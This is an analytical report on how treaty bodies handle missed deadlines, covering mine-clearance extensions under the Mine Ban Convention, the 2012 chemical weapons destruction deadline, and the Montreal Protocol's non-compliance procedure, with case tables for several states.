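Argentina was the first to file, on 11 March, but it has no clearance programme to describe. Its request concerns the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas and which the United Kingdom governs. The only obstacle Argentina cited was that it "does not exercise territorial control over the land to be demined". The United Kingdom maintains that the islands have no known or suspected contamination left and that no clearance obligation can exist without mined areas. The parties gave Argentina three more years and asked it to report any change in control. The extension lets Argentina avoid a breach without giving up its claim, and spares the other parties from ruling on sovereignty. Because it has nothing to do with how fast anyone can clear land, including it in a count of extensions overstates how many states are behind with their work.

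Colombia requested a deadline of 31 December 2030 and told the parties that it did not expect to finish by then. Armed groups are still laying mines there, and deminers cannot safely reach some areas. Colombia set milestones for 2025 to 2027 and promised to review its plan after that. This is arguably a more honest use of the procedure than Angola's, because nobody has to discover later that the date was unrealistic. But it also means that the deadline only sets when Colombia must come back to the parties with another request.

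Burkina Faso originally reported that it had no mined areas but has since discovered new ones, including some with homemade devices that meet the treaty's definition of a mine. It asked for three years to find out how much contamination it has, and Nigeria asked for three years with a similar aim. Both followed the advice to survey first, which the parties endorsed in 2012.

Cambodia's third extension depends heavily on Thailand. Cambodia promised the committee an updated work plan by August 2025, moved the date to the end of September and delivered the plan on 16 October. Surveying had stopped, and much of the remaining work is near the Thai border, where mines had injured Thai soldiers. Thailand was chairing the committee that year, and the United Kingdom presented the analysis of Cambodia's request in its place. The parties asked Cambodia for two updated plans instead of the usual one,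 and for regular reports on its cooperation with Thailand.

*Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges* (Hong, 2025) reported unanimous support for Cambodia's request. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's final report describes twelve of the fourteen decisions as unanimous, but not those on Cambodia and Argentina. The difference in wording may only be a matter of drafting, as there is no record of a vote against either.

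### Whether extensions have become routine

Critics of the procedure can point to the twelve full extensions granted in December 2025. In eight of them, the parties recorded that the state had not completed earlier commitments but still granted the new date. In eleven, they described the plan in the same words, as workable and well suited to monitoring. Those eleven included Zimbabwe, whose plan depends mainly on stable foreign funding, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose plan requires a ceasefire. Such nearly identical assessments give donors little help in deciding which programmes to back.

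Follow-up is also patchy. Six states owed updated work plans in 2025 under earlier extensions. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq and Ukraine delivered theirs by the December meeting, although Ukraine had announced in July that it was suspending the treaty. The parties acknowledged no plan from Chad, Guinea-Bissau or Niger. Three out of six is a poor result, because updated plans are the main tool for catching a failing programme halfway through an extension.

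The case for the procedure is that it produces information. When Angola made its second request, it listed 71.9 million square metres of land as suspected but unconfirmed, about a third of its total. By 2025 that figure was 2.2 million. Angola now has fairly precise locations for most of its known minefields, and some of its people are farming or building on land that had been needlessly off limits. Türkiye's previous extension came with an instruction to survey its remaining mined areas and submit, by 31 March 2025, a plan for finishing the work. Türkiye filed on 28 March.

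It is hard to say how much of this the procedure caused. Angola and its partners had their own reasons to survey, since it is much cheaper to cancel land than to clear it, though the parties also urged Angola to use better survey methods when they extended its deadline in 2017. Türkiye's plan is better evidence of an effect, because it included a specific date in response to a specific condition. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because no comparable group of affected states has gone without the procedure.

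In 2023, at the parties' request, the committee considered changing the procedure. The affected states it consulted saw no need for a change and said their main problem was a lack of resources. The committee concluded that the parties should avoid an "adversarial approach" and "undue pressure", and that most difficulties would ease if states followed recommendations from 2012. It also found that fewer than a handful of states had ever failed to keep to the timetable. That assessment was generous even then, because the same paper listed late and incomplete requests among the main challenges. It looks more generous after 2025, when nine of fourteen requests were late. By the committee's latest count, 42 states have "generally" followed the process.

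This is close to a pure statement of the managerial view, and it has considerable merit. Harsher questions would not have made a ceasefire in Congo more likely. But the committee's question about Angola's targets was hardly adversarial, and it produced the most important fact in the file. With almost no extra work, the committee could also print, beside each date a state requests, the date by which the state would finish at its recent pace. For Angola, those dates would be December 2030 and September 2031. The parties could still grant the 2030 date, but they would know to expect a fourth request.

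Judging by 2025, a state that asks for an extension can count on getting one. Extensions serve a purpose, because states usually come back knowing more about their contamination than before. Their weakness is that the new deadlines mostly match what states asked for.

The committee's membership may partly explain this. Its members are parties to the treaty, and some have minefields of their own. Burkina Faso received its extension and a seat on the committee at the same meeting in December 2025. Thailand chaired the committee that year and is now requesting an extension. Such states understand the work, and others may accept criticism from them more easily, but they also have a reason not to set a harsh precedent.

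Nine states have filed requests for the next meeting: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mali, Mauritania, Senegal, Serbia, Somalia, Sudan, Tajikistan and Thailand. The parties will decide on them in Geneva between 30 November and 4 December 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*. The parties are also due to decide by then whether to set up a voluntary trust fund for affected states that struggle to find donors, which would address the complaint those states made in 2023.

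Threatening to refuse a request is almost useless because the deadlines fall so soon after the meeting. Mauritania, Serbia, Tajikistan and Thailand all have deadlines on 31 December 2026, 27 days after the meeting closes, and no state can clear a minefield or rewrite a national plan in that time. The parties' nearest equivalent to a real refusal is a one-year extension, which they gave Senegal and Tajikistan. It keeps a state in compliance while it prepares a better request. So far the parties have used it for requests that came too late to examine, but they could equally use it when a state submits a request on time with targets it does not expect to meet.

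## What happens when no further extension is allowed

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no extension beyond 29 April 2012, whereas the parties to the Mine Ban Convention can always give a late state more time. On that day the United States still held about 2,800 tonnes of its most dangerous chemical agents, and Russia about 15,000. The other members had known for years that both countries would miss the deadline, but the treaty had no procedure for this.

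### Six years of warning

As a condition of their December 2006 extensions, the United States and Russia accepted Executive Council visits meant to show whether they could finish destroying their chemical weapons by 2012. It was already fairly clear that they could not. According to Arms Control Today's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended*, Russia had destroyed less than 3 percent of its stockpile by April 2006, and the United States had finished work at only two of seven depots. American officials had recently estimated that they would need until 2023.

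In its April 2006 request, the United States suggested that the Council might consider how to handle the problem "closer to the deadline". Masahiko Asada, who took part in the final stage of the treaty negotiations, quotes this suggestion in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), the fullest legal account of what followed.

The members waited almost four years after the American notice, until the Council's chairperson began consultations in January 2010. In February 2008 a senior US official, Donald Mahley, still thought it "too early" to address the matter formally, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008). He suggested a working group that could develop options over two or three years.

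Russia gave notice much later, on 28 June 2010, when its delegates estimated in informal consultations that they would finish in 2015. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, told the Council the next day. Horner's *Russia Revises Chemical Arms Deadline* reports that experts had long doubted the 2012 date, but this was the first official confirmation that Russia would miss it. Russia gave no public explanation. Libya, whose deadline had by then moved from 2010 to April 2012, gave notice in late 2011.

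Early notice probably made little difference to the pace of destruction, although it is supposed to give other parties time to help. The slowest part of the American programme was at two sites, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, where limited funding had delayed the work and other governments had little influence. Russia did need foreign money, but the G8 countries had already promised in 2002 to raise up to $20 billion for a broader programme that included destroying its chemical weapons. The main benefit of the notice was that it gave members six years to agree on a response before the breach, but they went nearly four of those years without formally discussing one.

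### Three options

In May 2011 the chairperson reported to the Council on three possible responses.

The members could have changed the deadline through the convention's fast route for technical changes to its annexes, since the 15-year cap on extensions is in an annex. A change that the Council recommends takes effect unless a member objects. But a single objection sends the proposal to the full Conference, and Iran would almost certainly have objected. Timing was also a problem, because a change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of its approval. If the Conference had approved one on 1 December 2011, it would have come into force at the end of May 2012, a month too late. The members had also stressed in late 2010 that nobody should do anything that might lead to "rewriting" the convention's provisions. It would have been hard to argue that moving the date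 for the two largest possessors, just before they missed it, was not rewriting.

The members could also have used Article XII, which lets them suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it or refer a grave case to the United Nations. According to Asada, the Council did not consider this viable. Members can suspend a state's rights only if the state has failed to meet a Council request to fix the problem by a set date, and the Council had made no such request. Referral to the Security Council would have been largely symbolic, since the United States and Russia have a veto there.

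There was also a political objection to sanctions. An ambassador to the OPCW, quoted anonymously in Arms Control Today's *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline*, called them "counterproductive" and warned of a huge risk to the system if members could not accommodate the missed deadline. He was presumably thinking of the harm a long quarrel could do to an organisation that usually worked by consensus. The two states were also destroying their weapons under inspection at great expense, and losing their votes would probably not have sped them up.

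The remaining option was Article VIII, paragraph 36, which covers doubts and concerns about compliance as well as established cases of non-compliance. The Council consults the state involved, can ask it to take corrective measures and can bring the matter to the Conference. This suits an advance notice because the members can act on a "concern" that a state will miss its deadline without deciding whether a breach has occurred. That avoids the difficulty Hungary ran into over the Danube dam.

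The Council's new chairman, Peter Goosen of South Africa, worked with delegations on a text. By September 2011, nearly everyone except Iran supported it. The anonymous ambassador thought the timing "almost as important as the content", because accusations would become much sharper if the deadline arrived without a decision.

On 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline, the Conference adopted the text by 101 votes to 1. Iran opposed it, so the other members had to vote or let one state block the decision. Members had seldom voted before, and the ambassador remembered their 2002 vote to remove the organisation's Director-General, José Bustani, as a "traumatic" break with consensus.

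### What the members required

In OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the members recalled that no further extension was possible and set out what would happen if the three states missed the date. The Council would meet immediately after the deadline, and the Director-General would report how much each state had destroyed and how much remained. If he reported that any state had fallen short, a set of measures would apply without another vote.

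The basic requirement was to finish "in the shortest time possible". The treaty already used similar language for states that join more than ten years after it entered into force. These states must destroy their weapons as soon as possible. Iraq came under that rule, so it was not in breach, even though it had not begun destroying the contents of two bombed and sealed bunkers.

Each late state also had to submit a detailed plan with its own planned completion date. The plan had to list every existing or planned destruction plant, with the kinds and approximate quantities of weapons each would destroy. It also had to give a yearly schedule for each existing plant and, if possible, for those still to be built. The Council would consider and "note" the plan. The decision gave it no power to reject a plan or insist on an earlier date, and the state's only duty regarding its planned date was to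 take "appropriate measures" to meet it.

Monitoring was much stricter. At every regular Council session, each late state had to report its progress in writing, including its steps to speed up the work and overcome problems, and answer for it in a closed briefing. The Director-General had to submit his own report to the same session, based on what his inspectors had seen. Delegates could therefore compare a government's account with an independent one several times a year, whereas members of the Mine Ban Convention mostly have to take a state's figures for cleared land on trust.

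The full Conference would review progress every year, and the periodic review conferences would do so in more depth. Delegations from the Council would visit the United States and Russia in alternate years, and Libya every second year, to see the plants and meet officials and, if possible, legislators. Including legislators was sensible because they approve the budgets, and plant managers can do little about a lack of money.

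The late states had to keep paying for both the destruction and the inspections that verified it. The treaty already required possessors to pay, so this was not a new penalty, but a longer programme cost them more. The members did not offer help with the cost, although in March 2012 the Council separately encouraged countries to assist Libya.

The United States was already doing some of this. In July 2011 the US ambassador, Robert Mikulak, had told the Council that his government was inviting Council members to visit every other year. The decision turned several voluntary US practices into obligations, which matters if a later government is less forthcoming.

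### What the three states did

The figures for April 2012 come from Arms Control Today's *Libya Sets Date to Destroy Chemical Arms*. They cover Category 1 weapons, which the treaty classes as the most dangerous, such as sarin, VX and mustard agent.

| | United States | Russia | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it would miss April 2012 | April 2006 | June 2010 | Late 2011 |
| Category 1 agents declared (tonnes) | 27,769 | 39,967 | 26.3 |
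| Destroyed by 29 April 2012 (tonnes) | 24,924 | 24,961 | 13.5 |
| Share destroyed | 90% | 62% | 51% |
| Completion date in the 2012 plan | September 2023 | December 2015 | December 2013 |
| Actual completion | July 2023 | September 2017 | Early 2014 |

Libya also had about 1,400 tonnes of less dangerous Category 2 chemicals, mostly ingredients for making weapons. It had destroyed 40 percent of them by the deadline and planned to finish in December 2016. The last of them went to Germany, where a specialised plant finished destroying them in November 2017.

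All three states finished. The United States did so eleven years after the treaty deadline and two months ahead of its own schedule. In 2006, its officials correctly estimated that it would finish in 2023, though its forecast later moved to 2021 before returning to 2023.

Russia's record shows that a plan is hard to check even with inspectors on site. In OPCW's *Overall Progress with Respect to the Destruction of the Remaining Chemical Weapons* (2012), the Director-General reported that Russia had destroyed 26,631 tonnes of chemical weapons by the end of August 2012. It had therefore destroyed about 420 tonnes a month since the deadline, and needed only about 330 a month to finish by December 2015. His staff considered Russia's measures "satisfactory", a fair judgment given these figures.

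But the remaining weapons were harder to destroy. In April 2014 Victor Kholstov, a senior Russian officer, told a visiting Council delegation that certain munitions with a complex design were especially slow and expensive to destroy. Russia had moved money to them from a plant at Kizner, which delayed construction there, and new safety rules caused further delays at the plant. In July Russia told the Council that work at Kizner would continue after 2015, and in December it gave the end of 2020 as the new date (Horner 2015, *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable*). Russia's average destruction rate since August 2012 had dropped to about 265 tonnes a month.

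This shows the risk of projecting a completion date from a state's recent pace. Anyone using that method would have seen the problem with Angola's mine clearance plan, but in 2012 would have thought Russia was ahead of schedule. It would have been better to check what kinds of weapon remained and whether the plants to destroy them existed. The Director-General's report did contain a clue, since it listed Kizner as a plant that was not yet operating and that inspectors had only just visited for the first time.

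The visits seem to have worked here. The Council learned of the obstacles twenty months before the planned date, from an official who could explain them. But it could not question whether Russia needed five more years. Russia finished in September 2017, more than three years ahead of its revised date. It may have been cautious after missing two deadlines, but a state has good reason to allow itself extra time when it sets its own date and nobody is entitled to refuse it.

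For the United States, the Director-General used yet another measure and reported to the Council on construction. The country destroyed nothing in the summer of 2012 and did not plan to start at Pueblo until late 2015 or at Blue Grass until 2020, so the tonnage destroyed would not have changed for three years. Construction was 96 percent complete at Pueblo and 53 percent at Blue Grass.

### Whether to call it non-compliance

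The members worded the 2011 decision carefully. They referred to the three states' "inability to fully meet" the deadline, attributed it to reasons unrelated to those states' commitment to the treaty, and did not describe any of them as being in violation or non-compliance. The OPCW likewise recorded in its annual report for 2012 that the three states "were unable to fully meet the final extended deadline".

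Iran objected to this. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". In explaining its vote, Iran said the text should have included recognition that the situation was non-compliance, a report to the United Nations on the threat to peace and security, a short fixed period for destroying the rest, and a special conference to review the results.

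The members had already partly met some of these demands. The Director-General was reporting to a committee of the UN General Assembly, and the annual reviews did much of what a special conference would have done. The demand for a fixed period was more justified, since Russia later changed its date. But the members had no good way to choose the date. If they had imposed 2015 on Russia, they would have faced the same problem three years later.

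Few delegates thought Iran was mainly interested in chemical weapons. Abadi did not mention Russia in his opening speech that November, even though Russia had five times as much agent left to destroy as the United States. Mikulak dismissed the speech as a "political rant". Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought the dissent had more to do with the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, according to Arms Control Today's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline*. He was probably right, but Iran's motives do not affect whether the United States was in breach.

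Iran had support on that question from David Koplow, a Georgetown law professor who had been special counsel for arms control at the US Defense Department from 2009 to 2011, according to Arms Control Law's *David Koplow’s New Article on US CWC Noncompliance* (2013). In *Train Wreck* (2013), Koplow concluded that the United States and Russia were both in material breach of the convention, even though neither had acted in bad faith and the remaining weapons had little military value. He considered the usual legal excuses, including impossibility, changed circumstances and force majeure, and found that none applied.

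The members' 2011 decision supports him. In it, they recalled an earlier statement that complete destruction "is essential for the realisation of the object and purpose of the Convention". That wording is very close to the legal definition of a material breach, but the members declined to apply the definition.

The best legal defence of the United States relies on Article IV, paragraph 10 of the same treaty, which requires each state to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment while it destroys its weapons. The argument is that the United States had to be late if it could meet the deadline only by compromising safety. Asada doubts that this duty overrides the deadline, and notes that in 2011 the United States mentioned the challenge of safe destruction but did not explicitly use it as a justification. The defence would also not explain delays caused by tight budgets.

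A more sympathetic argument is that the deadline was never realistic. Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, said that negotiators had perhaps underestimated the work involved. Paul Walker, an expert at the environmental group Global Green USA, called the date "arbitrary to begin with" and the dispute "a tempest in a teapot". That is a good reason to respond mildly, but it does not change the obligation, because both governments had accepted the date and the cap on extensions.

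Koplow wanted the United States to admit its breach publicly and accept the consequences. In the abstract of his article, he called the country's success in avoiding censure "misguided", because the United States has a long-term interest in strict compliance with arms control treaties. He acknowledged that American openness about the delay had helped, but he worried that if the most powerful states can negotiate to avoid the word "violation", weaker states will take the rule less seriously.

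This is hard to test. Every state that declared a stockpile has now destroyed what it declared, so the mild response did not visibly weaken the duty to destroy. But Koplow's concern extends to other treaties, and nobody can observe how governments would have behaved under those treaties if the United States had made a public admission in 2012.

Asada views what the members did more favourably, describing it as an informal non-compliance procedure similar to those in environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol. Under such procedures, a state can report its own difficulties, even before it is in breach, and the other parties focus on bringing it back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The American, Russian and Libyan notices served as self-reports, and the plans, reports and reviews served as a supervised return to compliance. Asada recalled no discussion of such a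 procedure during the negotiations, and supposed that the negotiators thought the extension clause already covered late destruction.

The chemical weapons members' 2011 decision adopted the kind of supervision used in environmental procedures, but it differed from them in three ways. It applied to three named states, while environmental procedures are standing arrangements that apply to any party. It provided no assistance, though environmental procedures often do. It also made no finding of non-compliance, which some environmental procedures involve. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, the body that enforces emissions targets must declare a party non-compliant before it applies consequences.

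They also left the treaty basis of their decision vague, citing the Conference's general powers to promote the treaty's purpose and ensure compliance but no particular article. Asada compares this with the removal of Bustani, when members also relied on a general power to take a step the treaty does not specifically authorise. An international tribunal later set aside the removal because Bustani had not had a fair hearing, but it accepted that the Conference's powers were broad.

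The members' silence left open whether a breach had occurred. The United States had long maintained that each state decides for itself whether another has violated the convention. On that view, Iran could treat the United States as non-compliant whatever the Conference wrote.

The 101 states that voted in favour had knowingly accepted the delay, so they would have struggled to invoke it later as a ground for suspending the treaty. They insisted that the obligation continued, but did not expressly reserve their right to respond if a state missed its new date. A sentence reserving that right would have been easy to add and might have given the planned dates some force.

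### Albania and Japan

Albania was treated less gently than the United States, at least in words. In December 2006, Arms Control Today still predicted that Albania would be the only possessor to meet the original deadline of 29 April 2007. Two days before the deadline, Albania formally told the Council that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. Albania finished in July.

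Albania's delay lasted less than three months, yet Kelle called it "technical non-compliance". Asada agrees that Albania technically violated the treaty, but thinks force majeure might excuse it. The seriousness of a delay evidently did not determine how people described it. (The description did not last, either. In the 2011 decision, the members welcomed Albania's destruction of its weapons "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", with no mention of the missed date.)

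The Council had no practical use for two days' notice, but it also had little to do. A breakdown shortly before the end of a small programme is different from a forecast, years ahead, that a plant will not be built in time. A procedure for advance notice should probably require a state to report a problem within days of learning of it, so that notice shortly before a deadline is acceptable if the problem is new.

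Japan has a more flexible deadline for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The Council can change the deadline in exceptional circumstances if China requests it, alone or jointly with Japan. In July 2006 it accepted a joint request to move the date from 2007 to April 2012. When that date also proved too early, the Council encouraged the two governments to agree on a plan, which it endorsed in February 2012. The new targets were 2016 for most sites and 2022 for Haerbaling in the north-east, where an estimated 300,000 or more munitions were buried. The two countries now aim to finish at Haerbaling in 2027.

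Üzümcü reported in May 2012 that Japan's deadline, too, had "not been fully met", but he did not call this non-compliance. The case caused much less controversy, probably because China, where the weapons were buried, had helped write each new schedule. Its agreement gave the Council some assurance that the extra time was reasonable. Nobody could give similar consent on behalf of everyone whom American or Russian stockpiles might threaten.

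### Stockpiled mines

The parties to the Mine Ban Convention have been more willing to call a missed deadline non-compliance. Each state has four years to destroy its stockpiled mines and cannot get an extension. Belarus, Greece and Türkiye missed their deadline of 1 March 2008, and Ukraine missed its deadline of 1 June 2010. Türkiye finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017. In December 2025, the parties still described Greece and Ukraine as "in non-compliance with Article 4", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's final report.

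The parties attached no penalty to that description, but asked Greece and Ukraine to present a time-bound plan, proceed as soon as possible and keep the other parties informed. Members of the chemical weapons treaty made roughly the same requests in 2011, but they also had inspectors to check the results, a fixed reporting schedule and official visits. The report mentions an update from Greece at the meeting and none from Ukraine. By listing Ukraine despite its announced suspension of the treaty, the parties showed that they still considered it bound by its obligations.

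Formally calling a state non-compliant does not appear to have had much effect on how quickly it destroyed its weapons. The United States, Russia and Libya finished without being given that label, while Greece and Ukraine received it and have not finished. This is weak evidence because the cases differ in many other ways. Ukraine is at war and does not want to give up weapons, and the United States had plenty of money and a domestic law that required destruction. But if the label alone put strong pressure on governments, it should have had some effect over seventeen years in Greece, a country at peace.

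The label does matter for the other parties' legal position and for how evenly they apply the rules. A formal finding would have made it easier to suspend a state's rights if it stopped cooperating. It would also have spared Albania and Greece the impression that a missed deadline counts as a violation for small countries but only as an inability to comply for large ones.

Leaving the word out also gave the chemical weapons members some bargaining power. The United States and Russia wanted to avoid the word, and neither opposed a decision that committed them to years of reports, briefings and visits. The members got those commitments five months before the deadline, when both governments still had something to gain from an agreed text. By contrast, the mine ban parties were still asking Greece for a plan in 2025, long after its deadline had passed.

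## Self-reported non-compliance under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has a standing procedure for non-compliance, which a state can start by reporting itself. The procedure was already about twenty years old in 2011, when the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to improvise a way to supervise late states.

A non-compliance procedure nearly became part of the original treaty. According to David Victor's *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), the United States proposed an elaborate one late in the negotiations, and some European delegates thought it was a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators left the details for later. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992, after Norway and others had argued for a tougher procedure.

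### From first letter to decision

A case can start in three ways under *Annex IV*, the text of the non-compliance procedure published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat.

| Who starts the case | What they do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Another party | Writes to the secretariat with its concerns and supporting information | The secretariat forwards the letter within two weeks, and the accused state has three months to reply, or longer if it needs it |
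| The secretariat | Notices a possible breach while preparing its report and asks the state to explain | If three months pass without a reply, or the matter stays unresolved, the secretariat informs the committee and the meeting of the parties |
| The state itself (paragraph 4) | Explains in writing why it cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts" | The secretariat passes the letter to the committee |

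Under paragraph 4, the state must describe the circumstances it considers "the cause of its non-compliance". That wording best fits a state already in breach, but it does not stop a state from writing before it is in breach. The paragraph sets no date by which a state that expects to be late must write.

All three routes lead to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected for two years and normally meets twice a year. It can ask for more information, and can gather information in a country that invites it. In July 2026 a secretariat official told the committee that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. The committee must seek an "amicable solution" that respects the treaty. A state whose case is under discussion, even if it sits on the committee, can take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendation.

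The committee then sends its recommendation, often with a draft decision, to the annual meeting of the parties. The text requires the committee's report to reach the parties at least six weeks before they meet. But in 2025 the committee finished its second meeting on 1 November and the parties met the following week, so governments had only days to consider the latest cases.

The parties choose from a list of three kinds of measure. Item A is assistance, such as money and technology, item B is a caution, and item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, in line with the general international rules on suspending treaties. A typical decision combines A and B. The state keeps receiving help, and the parties warn it that they will consider C if it does not return to compliance.

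### Russia and its neighbours in 1995

Industrial countries had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting gases, by the start of 1996. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine each told the committee that they would miss this deadline. These were the first formal submissions the committee received, as it had mostly worked on getting missing data until then. Victor describes the breaches as "imminent", so the submissions count as advance notices, though they came less than a year before the deadline.

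Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were the hard cases because they needed expensive projects to comply. The committee could discuss a problem, publicise it and make recommendations, but Victor found that these powers had directly influenced only states that could comply fairly easily. The five countries also could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, the treaty's source of aid, because it serves only developing countries.

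The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the treaty, provided the money. It agreed to pay only if the committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance. The committee had no power to spend money or punish countries, but it could hold up a country's funding by rejecting its plan. It expected to review each country's progress regularly.

The parties also limited Russia's exports of the banned substances. Russia objected, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. Donor governments later paid, through the World Bank, to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

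The parties took six decisions on Russia between 1995 and 2002 and only one on Poland, according to the index in UNEP's *Non-compliance by individual parties*. All five of the 1995 decisions have titles beginning "Compliance with the Montreal Protocol by", while a 1996 decision on the Czech Republic has "Non-compliance" in its title. The parties may have chosen the milder wording out of tact towards states that had come forward, but they also used it for several other countries in the late 1990s. A 2011 decision on Russia has "Non-compliance" in its title.

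### A plan with yearly limits

Most current cases concern two later groups of gases, both used mainly for cooling. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs but still damage the ozone layer, so the parties count them in tonnes weighted by that damage. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the parties count them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A country's annual "consumption" is roughly its production plus imports, minus exports.

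Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state with about 100,000 people, shows how a plan of action works. Its HFC limit is 25,280 tonnes a year, based mainly on its consumption from 2020 to 2022. A volcano erupted there in 2021, during the pandemic, and the reconstruction and new hotels that followed needed a lot of cooling equipment. In 2024 the country reported consuming 45,975 tonnes.

The country first offered to return to compliance in 2034 or 2035. Many committee members thought this far too slow, and one suggested 2029. The country replied that its existing equipment would last until about 2035 and that small islands pay more for new technology. In November 2025 the parties declared it in non-compliance and asked for a revised plan. The new plan, dated June 2026, brings the date forward to 2027. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*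 (2026) includes the draft decision that the parties will consider at their next meeting.

| Year | Treaty limit (tonnes) | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25,280 | 45,975 reported |
| 2025 | 25,280 | 17,599 reported |
| 2026 | 25,280 | Up to 36,002 under the plan |
| 2027 | 25,280 | Within the treaty limit under the plan |

The country got back within its limit in 2025 by cutting import quotas, but the cuts were so sharp that technicians struggled to service existing equipment, and it raised the quotas again in January 2026. In its plan, the country therefore says it will exceed its limit by 42 percent in 2026. If it uses its full allowance, it will have averaged about 33,000 tonnes a year from 2024 to 2026, nearly a third more than the treaty permits.

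This is still a better outcome than members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got from Russia, because they could only note its completion dates. The ozone parties rejected a proposed date and got one about eight years earlier. The task was much smaller than Russia's, and the country wanted help, for which the Multilateral Fund has approved about $2.1 million over the years. The plan also commits the government to enforcing quotas more strictly by 2027 and to training technicians, so the parties can check more than one yearly figure.

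The committee detects missed targets by comparing each country's annual data with its limit or plan. This is simple but slow, because figures for one year are not due until 30 September of the next. In October 2024, Tajikistan reported 2023 consumption 8 percent over its limit. The secretariat asked for an explanation in July 2025, the parties declared the country in non-compliance that November, and its plan was due in March 2026. By July 2026, two and a half years after the end of 2023, Tajikistan had not sent a plan and had reported a similar excess for 2024.

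### North Korea's warnings

North Korea also warned the secretariat that it would miss its targets, and later became the first country to have its trading rights suspended.

In July 2025 its representative gave the committee a history of the case, which appears in UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). He said the supply of equipment for making substitutes had stopped in 2014. In April 2019 his government told the secretariat that it could no longer meet its HCFC target for that year. In May 2020 it wrote again that it was unlikely to achieve the 35 percent cut due in 2020. In October 2020 it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, on condition that it received money and technical help.

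North Korea never received the help, because UN Security Council sanctions made projects in the country essentially impossible. It kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 but exceeded the limits in the other years. The figures are in UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), which covers the committee's autumn 2025 meeting.

| Year | Production limit | Production reported | Consumption limit | Consumption reported |
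|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

(Figures are in tonnes weighted by ozone damage.)

The 2021 excess was trivial. In March 2024 two North Korean officials attributed it to a calculation error, but their government never filed a correction, and the committee kept asking for a formal explanation. The 2023 excess was serious because the plan required production to stop. In 2024, when only the treaty's ordinary limits applied, consumption exceeded its limit by about 1 percent and production exceeded its limit by 21 percent.

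The parties cautioned North Korea three times. In November 2025 they suspended all trade in HCFCs between it and other parties until it returns to compliance or they decide otherwise. Committee members who supported this pointed to the long list of unanswered requests. Their complaint is reasonable, because the committee cannot supervise a government that does not reply. But several members had acknowledged in July that the country's difficulties were beyond the committee's control, and they had no questions for its representative after his statement. The committee did not ask the secretariat for a summary of what the sanctions allow until July 2026, eight months after the suspension.

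The suspension probably has little practical effect. North Korea's 2024 figures show that it consumed almost 30 tonnes more HCFCs than it produced, which implies net imports of that amount. But by the time of the suspension, no party had reported exporting any to it after 2021. Either some of the figures are wrong or HCFCs are entering the country unrecorded, and a ban on legal trade would fix neither problem.

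North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" and said it would continue to carry out its obligations. A staff member from its mission to Thailand met the secretariat several times in July 2026. The committee has since asked for a stable channel of communication, possibly through a third country, and for a study of whether an online workshop is feasible. UNEP could offer advice and information despite the sanctions, but North Korea has not asked for either.

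The parties acted against North Korea after years of excess consumption and silence, so their action should not be read as punishment for giving notice. The notices did not protect it from that action, however. A state that says it can comply only with help needs someone with the power to provide that help, as the Global Environment Facility did for Russia. When no one can, the parties should say so before accepting a plan that depends on it.

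### How often states report themselves

The parties have taken more than 150 decisions on individual states since 1995, but the index does not show how each case began. At its two most recent meetings, which are only a small sample, the committee took up six new cases of excess consumption. Only Israel invoked paragraph 4. The other five cases began with a letter from the secretariat, and none began with a complaint from another party.

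| Country | Gas and year | Limit | First reported | Excess | How the case began | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | HCFCs, 2024 | 1.60 | 4.33 | 171% | Its own submission | Back within its limit |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | HFCs, 2024 | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% | Secretariat letter | Revised plan submitted |
| Tajikistan | HFCs, 2023 | 424,270 | 457,613 | 8% | Secretariat letter | No plan |
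| Zambia | HFCs, 2024 | 699,513 | 1,166,837 | 67% | Secretariat letter | Closed after corrections |
| Mali | HFCs, 2024 | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% | Secretariat letter | Seeking a higher limit |
| Cabo Verde | HFCs, 2024 | 38,791 | 108,546 | 180% | Secretariat letter | No reply |

Victor described the secretariat as "highly reluctant" to start cases in the 1990s, but it now starts nearly all of them, at least in this sample.

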